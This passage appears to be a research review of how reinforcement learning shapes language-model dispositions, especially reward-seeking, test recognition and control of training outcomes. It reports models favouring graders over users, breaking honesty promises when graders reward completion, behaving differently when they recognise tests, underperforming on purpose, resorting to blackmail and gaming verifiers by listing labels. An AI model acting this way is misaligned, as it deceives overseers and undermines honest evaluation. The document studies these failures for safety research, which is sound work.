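Geodesic's example has one task, whereas *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, examines training on many kinds of task, or *environments*, at once. Its toy model divides attempts into those in which the AI model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. The AI model could in principle earn a perfect score either way, since it can learn good actions for each environment without representing the idea of a reward.

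Whether reinforcement learning favors reasoning about reward or doing the task directly depends partly on the *skill gap*, which is how much better attempts do when the model reasons about reward. It also depends on *learnability*, which is how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice. If the model masters the task directly before reward-seeking has become common, reasoning about reward no longer increases its reward and stops spreading.

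Adding environments can change whether a model learns reward-seeking or task-specific skills faster, because of *transfer*, which is how much practice in one environment helps in another. A trick for fixing database code may be useless in a chemistry problem, but working out what a grader checks could help with both. Suppose practice at reward-seeking in one environment counts for 5% as much in every other environment, while practice at task-specific skills counts for 0.5%. With a single environment, both get one unit of practice per round. With 100 environments, reward-seeking gets 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 units in each, and task-specific skill gets about 1.5. With 1,000 environments, the figures are about 51 and 6.

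Under these assumptions, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare, if training is varied enough. *Physics of RL* finds that the number of environments needed rises as the starting probability falls, roughly linearly on a log-log plot. The result held in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and similarity, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

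This is the strongest theoretical argument for convergence in this area, because it allows models with quite different starting points to end up with the same disposition. However, it depends almost entirely on its assumptions about transfer and advantage, and nobody knows whether they hold in large models. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward, which its author calls unrealistic. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training might favour general skills of every kind, including harmless ones, and reward-seeking would have to compete with those as well as with narrow tricks.

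Reinforcement learning also can't amplify a disposition whose starting probability is zero. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that what a model tries during training determines which motivations the reward evaluates. If a trainer could keep reward-seeking from ever appearing, training would have nothing to amplify, but this is hard to guarantee over millions of attempts.

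### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Both toy models begin by assuming what the competing behaviours are. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how any measurable trait changes, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *T* the average of *s* over all the model's answers. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

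Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω·Δ*s*]

The covariance is the *selection* term. It is positive when answers that show more of the trait become more probable. The second part, *transmission*, is the average change in each answer's trait score, weighted by ω. It is zero for a trait judged from the text alone, such as flattery, because the update doesn't change the score of a given answer. It can be nonzero for a trait measured from a model's activations, since the update may change how the model represents the same answer.

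Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Out of 100 answers, 40 follow the hint, and 20 of those are right. Of the other 60 answers, 18 are right. An update makes every right answer 10% more probable, so the wrong answers become about 6% less probable. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 40% to 40.8%, even though following the hint is not itself rewarded. If only 4 of the 40 answers that followed the hint had been right, the share would have fallen to 39.4%.

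Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four-option questions. They varied how often the hints in training were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained the model with three random seeds at each setting. They measured how far the model's answers shifted towards a wrong hint on 512 new questions. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

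The close match between the Price equation and the measured changes is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because the equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the updated model. The equation can therefore be used to explain a change after each step, but not to forecast where training will end. The experiment is more informative because only the relationship between hints and right answers changed, while the model, training method and reward rule stayed the same. Models with half a billion parameters are poor at arithmetic, so this one probably had more to gain from hints than a stronger model would.

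Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a separate framework with a similar aim. It breaks down changes in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause them, so that researchers can measure those pressures. The paper tests the framework across several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This agrees with *Physics of RL*, but the two aren't independent, because van der Weij commented on drafts of that earlier post.

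Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, gives some evidence that a trainer can predict the outcome of reinforcement learning before the run. Reflection AI measured how often each behaviour occurred after supervised fine-tuning and how much advantage it had under the reward, which are the two quantities in Geodesic's equation. Together, these quantities predicted the gains in reward across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79, and also whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink. That correlation leaves more than a third of the variation in the gains unexplained, and the method helps only with behaviours that someone has thought to measure.

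### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a model disposed to please its grader usually behaves the same way as one disposed to help its user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two dispositions by giving models false beliefs about what the grader and the user each want.

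They chose programming style questions with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a *comprehension*, a more compact form. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on about 20 million tokens of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The model is following the grader if the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, and following the users if it writes fewer.

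The two parties' preferences have to conflict because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models tended to assume that the others shared its preference. A shift in style therefore didn't show whom the model was trying to please. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of an instruction in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the instruction or recognise it as a test.

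The method was checked on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please.

They then applied the method to several checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from early to late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at acting on whatever they had read.

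Another test examined a more serious behavior than code style. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete a task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who valued honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who valued completing the task. The last column below compares the odds that the model broke its promise under the two sets.

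| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards completion | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. When those beliefs favored honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so an ordinary honesty test could have given it a good score.

Someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed much of the change, because the early and late checkpoints both discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking. Training that directly rewarded cheating had a larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

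The o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but all the checkpoints came from a single run. The result can't show whether another run of o3 would have developed the same way, let alone another company's model.

### A failed reproduction on an open model

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the same test was tried on a different model, Olmo 3, in December 2026 during ARENA, a training course in AI safety. Olmo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

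The two cases differ in nearly everything that could matter, including the pretrained model, the stages before reinforcement learning, the tasks and graders, and the amount of training. Geodesic's equation would explain the result if Olmo rarely reasoned about graders to begin with. *Physics of RL* would explain it if Olmo's tasks were too few or too similar. The documents may also have had less influence on Olmo's behaviour than on o3's. Højmark and colleagues found that even their models often failed to recall the implanted beliefs in some environments, and a model that doesn't recall what its grader rewards can't act on it. The failed reproduction is therefore evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produces a detectable reward-seeker, but longer or more varied training might still produce one in Olmo.

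Other work suggests that Olmo can also change in this way. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* tracks how often the model states that it is being tested. Olmo 3.1 differs from Olmo 3 only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, yet its 32-billion-parameter version makes such statements roughly twice as often as Olmo 3's. These statements were almost absent in pretraining, became more frequent with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and became more frequent again with reinforcement learning.

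A model probably needs to recognise a test before it can try to please the grader, though it can recognise one without trying to please anyone. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, some seven-billion-parameter Olmo models also became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat for reward, and the rate of misalignment depended on the set-up.

### The method or the tasks?

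The hint experiment is evidence that reinforcement learning does not lead to the same disposition regardless of what it rewards. How deferential the same model became under the same method depended on how reliable its hints had been. If the disposition were always the same, a developer could do little about it except use less reinforcement learning.

In work published in June 2026, OpenAI built a dataset of realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and rewarded models for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. On over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour, these models did better than models that had received the same amount of computation without this training. Good behaviour can therefore generalise broadly, as bad behaviour does in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

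Højmark and colleagues' findings complicate this result, because a model that had learned to satisfy graders would also do well on benchmarks of good behaviour. To test for this, researchers could take the models trained on beneficial traits, give them contrasting beliefs about their graders, and see whether the good behaviour remained.

Shared flaws in the tasks can also make models alike. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has to infer a logical rule from labelled examples. The automatic checker tests only whether the answer gives each example the right label, so a model can pass by listing the labels without finding a rule. Models trained by reinforcement learning on these tasks systematically stopped looking for rules and listed the labels instead. Different companies that used such a checker would reward the same shortcut, which could make their models similar.

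The same reward can still have different effects on different pretrained models. Rewards unrelated to correctness have improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models nearly as much as correct rewards, but have barely helped Olmo and Llama models. Presumably such training brings out something that Qwen had already learned. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can also lead a single model to use different strategies for different problems. The model saw these strategies in its pretraining data, so the variety of that data still matters.

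Experiments in 2025 found that reinforcement learning changes weights in similar places in a given pretrained model, even when the dataset and training recipe differ. This is only weak evidence that the method itself produces similar dispositions, because two runs can change the same weights in opposite directions. The finding does suggest that the pretrained network constrains where reinforcement learning can easily make changes.

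On balance, the content of the tasks explains most of the observed convergence. Reward-seeking may be an exception. Deferring to hints helps only where hints are reliable, and listing labels helps only where the checker fails to reject it, but working out what the grader rewards can help with any task whose reward the model can infer. Reinforcement learning would then always push models towards reward-seeking, and the tasks would determine how strongly. The difference between o3 and Olmo fits this account, but the two cases differ in too many ways to confirm it.

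Developers might try to weaken the pressure by removing text about how graders work from the pretraining data. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, supports removing descriptions of specific training environments and tests, because the model would be less likely to recognise them and less able to exploit them. Removing general knowledge about grading is riskier. Current models often satisfy an automated grader's exact criteria without considering the purpose of the task, and their knowledge of graders may help to confine this habit to automated grading. A model that can't distinguish automated grading from working for people might still learn the habit, since training would still reward it, and then apply it to people as well. Puria presents this as a possibility, not the most likely outcome. Reward reinforces whatever motive produced a successful answer, and nobody can yet reliably predict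 which motive will take over when a trainer removes another.

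## What control over a disposition would require in a frontier training run

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually train one very large model at a time, which limits how they can apply the four tests of control. They can test for reach by checking whether the finished model has the disposition they wanted, and for persistence by comparing saved copies from successive stages. Specificity is harder to test because they must guess which side effects to look for. Predictability is the hardest because one good result is weak evidence of what the same training recipe would produce again.

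### The cost of repeating a run

The natural way to test predictability is to repeat the whole run with different seeds and count the failures. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model like those of Tice and colleagues, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, needs about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at about a third of its top speed would take roughly 20,000 hours to train the model once, and roughly 200,000 hours to train it with ten seeds.

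If the recipe fails with probability *p*, the chance that all ten models turn out well is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is 26%. So even ten good runs out of ten can't rule out a failure rate of 25% at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with them | H100 hours for 6.9-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 200,000 |
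| 59 | 5% | 1.2 million |
| 299 | 1% | 6 million |

These figures assume the developer notices every failure. If its tests catch only half of them, the limit after ten clean runs rises to 52%. Ten runs are also too few to compare two recipes. If five of ten models fail without an intervention and one of ten fails with it, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

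Some outside researchers could do this at small scale. Geodesic Research has access to Isambard, a British supercomputer with about 5,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Isambard could finish ten such runs in under two days if it did nothing else. Ten runs of a model that takes a thousand times as much computation would occupy it for about four and a half years.

Repeating only the later stages takes less compute. Geodesic Research has moved away from full pretraining runs, partly because it found that midtraining was enough and partly to start from larger open models. But copies trained from the same pretrained network share whatever that network acquired by chance. This matters little to a developer that only wants to know what its own network will do, but more to anyone asking whether the recipe would work again, in the next model or at another company.

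### Whether smaller models can stand in

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied over 100 training pipelines for small agents and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. A frontier developer can't run that many variations of its own training, so it has to rely on results from smaller models.

Some results do carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip, and the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. If the methods kept working through three such increases in size, they would cover a factor of about a hundred. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling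 positive traits* describes a test on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using an approach close to the one in *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li and colleagues. Fine-tuning on chats instilled the wanted traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training data.

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect on 6.9-billion-parameter models, but in the larger reasoning model that OpenAI trained, they had little effect outside the original test. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements when Anthropic applied their methods to its production models, but they ran most of their experiments on its small and mid-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about the effect of scale.

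A disposition can also depend on an ability that earlier models lack. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time, and 53% when the prompt began with a notice that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same notice cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. Someone who had studied only Fable 5.1 would have concluded that the notice hardly matters. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

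Trends may be a better guide than single results. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking follows a straight-line trend. If real models did the same, a developer could find the line with small runs and extend it to larger ones. That would require measuring reward-seeking reliably at every size.

### Measuring a disposition when the model recognises tests

In practice, a developer can't measure a disposition directly in its finished model. It has only test scores, so it also needs to know how often the training recipe fails. As Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out, calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

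Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%, which is too low but still alarming. If it recognises 99% of them, they will measure 0.1%, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

Current models recognise many tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read internal states and had a judge score each transcript of an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic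 offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or in which direction.

It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models studied did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the notice used there mentioned agents' behaviour and so hinted at what the benchmark measured.

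Training can also change what a model writes about tests without making the cause clear. In March 2026, OpenAI described *metagaming*, reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. Metagaming increased during o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities. The table compares a late checkpoint from that stage with the released model, which had also received alignment training.

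| Test | Answers with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log test's apparent success would amount to control over a disposition only if the model learned to act well for good reasons. OpenAI can't yet tell whether it did, or whether it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders.

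Developers can spoil a test by training a model on similar scenarios. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios resembling their blackmail test, it misbehaved less on that test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training of this kind and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

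One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes de-identified conversations with an earlier model and has the new model continue them. The new model has less reason to suspect that such a conversation is a test. However, these conversations contain few situations in which a model has serious power, so they can't show how the new model would use that power. Højmark and colleagues used another method on o3, contrasting beliefs about the grader. This method doesn't depend on hiding the test, but each comparison requires two extra rounds of fine-tuning.

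### What developers say they do

Anthropic has given one of the most detailed public accounts of shaping a model's character before reinforcement learning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. The model trains first on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on carefully written conversations, and then through reinforcement learning in varied safety environments.

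In the most effective conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the blackmail test and similar tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples written to resemble the tests did. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

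It is harder to tell how much the constitution contributed to the released models. In outside tests, Claude Sonnet 4 broke the constitution's rules about 15% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 about 7.3% and Sonnet 4.6 about 1.9%. Sonnet 4.5 had no special training on the constitution, so the rate had roughly halved before that training began. The developer also changes many things between models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the constitution's effect.

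Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists experience with earlier models and monitoring of the training data and environments as evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the same rating for Mythos 5.2, but finds no meaningful difference between that model's training summary and those of earlier models. Outsiders therefore can't use the summary to connect a change in behaviour with a change in training.

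Developers could learn more from successive models by publishing a forecast of the intended changes and likely side effects before each run. Each release would then test the forecasting method, even though the training recipe had changed. Ten correct forecasts would put an upper bound of 26% on the method's error rate, by the same arithmetic as before, if the next model were no harder to predict than the last ten. Kutasov and colleagues already do something similar internally. Their process ends with a large run, which they monitor for expected improvements and unexpected effects.

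OpenAI has concentrated more on reinforcement learning and testing. It rewards beneficial traits directly and has begun to track how behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in real use. Its researchers are still interested in midtraining, which they think is more likely to be adopted than changes to pretraining because it is easier to try safely.

Geodesic Research wants to give companies that train frontier models methods that have passed a hard test. It suspects that long reinforcement learning on capabilities is the most important source of misalignment, and that misaligned goals may be hard to remove once a model has them. It therefore concentrates on the safety-relevant properties a model brings to reinforcement learning from earlier training stages, which its *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the *pre-RL alignment checkpoint*.

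The ideal starting model would rarely try out misaligned ways of thinking, would be slow to learn them even when trained on them, and wouldn't carry them into new situations or become broadly misaligned because of them. To see how close they can get to this, researchers at Geodesic prepare large open models in different ways and then train them with reinforcement learning like that used in production. They mostly use Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model roughly as capable as o4-mini. OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining had largely faded at that level of capability, so the results should bear directly on the disagreement.

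### Actions or motivations

None of this controls a disposition unless training changes a model's motivations, not only its actions. In November 2026, Puria argued that researchers should say which part of the process they mean to change: the motivations a model tends to act on before reinforcement learning, the actions those motivations produce, how reward strengthens the motivations, or which motivation gets credit for a rewarded action.

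Inoculation prompting is meant to change the last of these. If the prompt permits cheating, a model that cheats might be following instructions, and the reward would then strengthen obedience. Or the model might cheat to get the reward, in which case training strengthens reward-seeking and ties it to prompts of that kind. The model's actions in training are the same in both cases. Puria argues that nobody can yet determine in advance which will happen, so the method fails the test of predictability even where it works.

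The Anthropic experiments suggest that training data can influence more than a model's actions. Training on examples in which the assistant avoided the temptation reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and training on examples in which it also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. But the reasons a model gives may not be the ones it acts on, as with the model that quoted the dispatchers' charter and then chose the cheaper crew. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models, including Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Apparently, a model could learn what Claude's character is without fully adopting it.

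Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes limiting what a model knows instead, by filtering details of specific training environments, tests and oversight out of the pretraining data. Cam considers this technically feasible but says the case for it rests on intuition and conceptual argument. Geodesic is running experiments on it. A practical advantage is that a developer can check whether a model knows how a particular test works much more easily than it can check why the model behaved well.

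### What each view recommends

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* implies that if learned structure is contingent, developers should inspect models during training. A developer would save copies throughout the run, test each for the dispositions it cares about, and return to an earlier copy if a bad disposition appeared. During reinforcement learning on capabilities, o3's reasoning about tests rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, so regular checks would have revealed the trend long before the end. Such checks would work less well for a disposition that appears suddenly or that the model doesn't put into words.

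The same view favours standard training recipes across laboratories, so that they could learn more from each other's safety results. A standard would have to be very detailed, because a single rewriting step made most of the difference in Anthropic's experiment, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that details they haven't documented may matter elsewhere. Even an exact copy of the recipe wouldn't be enough if the outcome depended on the random seed. If every company used the same recipe, they would also share any flaw that its designers had missed.

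If dispositions converge, early nudges will mostly have no lasting effect, and developers should change the tasks or the objective instead. Apollo Research's trait selection decomposition could help them measure which pressures spread a trait. *Physics of RL* implies that less varied tasks would make reward-seeking less likely, but variety also makes models broadly capable. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding variety to *safety* training helped, so developers shouldn't cut variety everywhere.

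Different laboratories should then also expect the same failures. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, expects them all to see models recognize when they are being tested. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run in which mentions of being tested became more frequent, even though the researchers had first removed all examples that contained them. Cam notes that GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5.2, which come from different companies, have both reasoned about how training would change them. However, vigji found no increase in reward-seeking in Olmo 3.

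If training runs converge on similar structure, each company's model would count as another trial of roughly the same process, so repeated runs would be less scarce. A failure at one company would be a warning to all of them and worth reporting quickly, even if the others had seen nothing similar. If structure is contingent, ten companies' models are single trials of ten different recipes, and each recipe could still fail up to 95% of the time.

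The recommendations are harder to separate for reward-seeking. A developer that expects convergence would repair its graders until reasoning about them earned no extra reward. But a model that works for the score and one that works for the user would then earn the same reward, and in Geodesic's toy model, the starting point decides which motive dominates when rewards are equal. Better graders would therefore make the preparation before reinforcement learning matter more.
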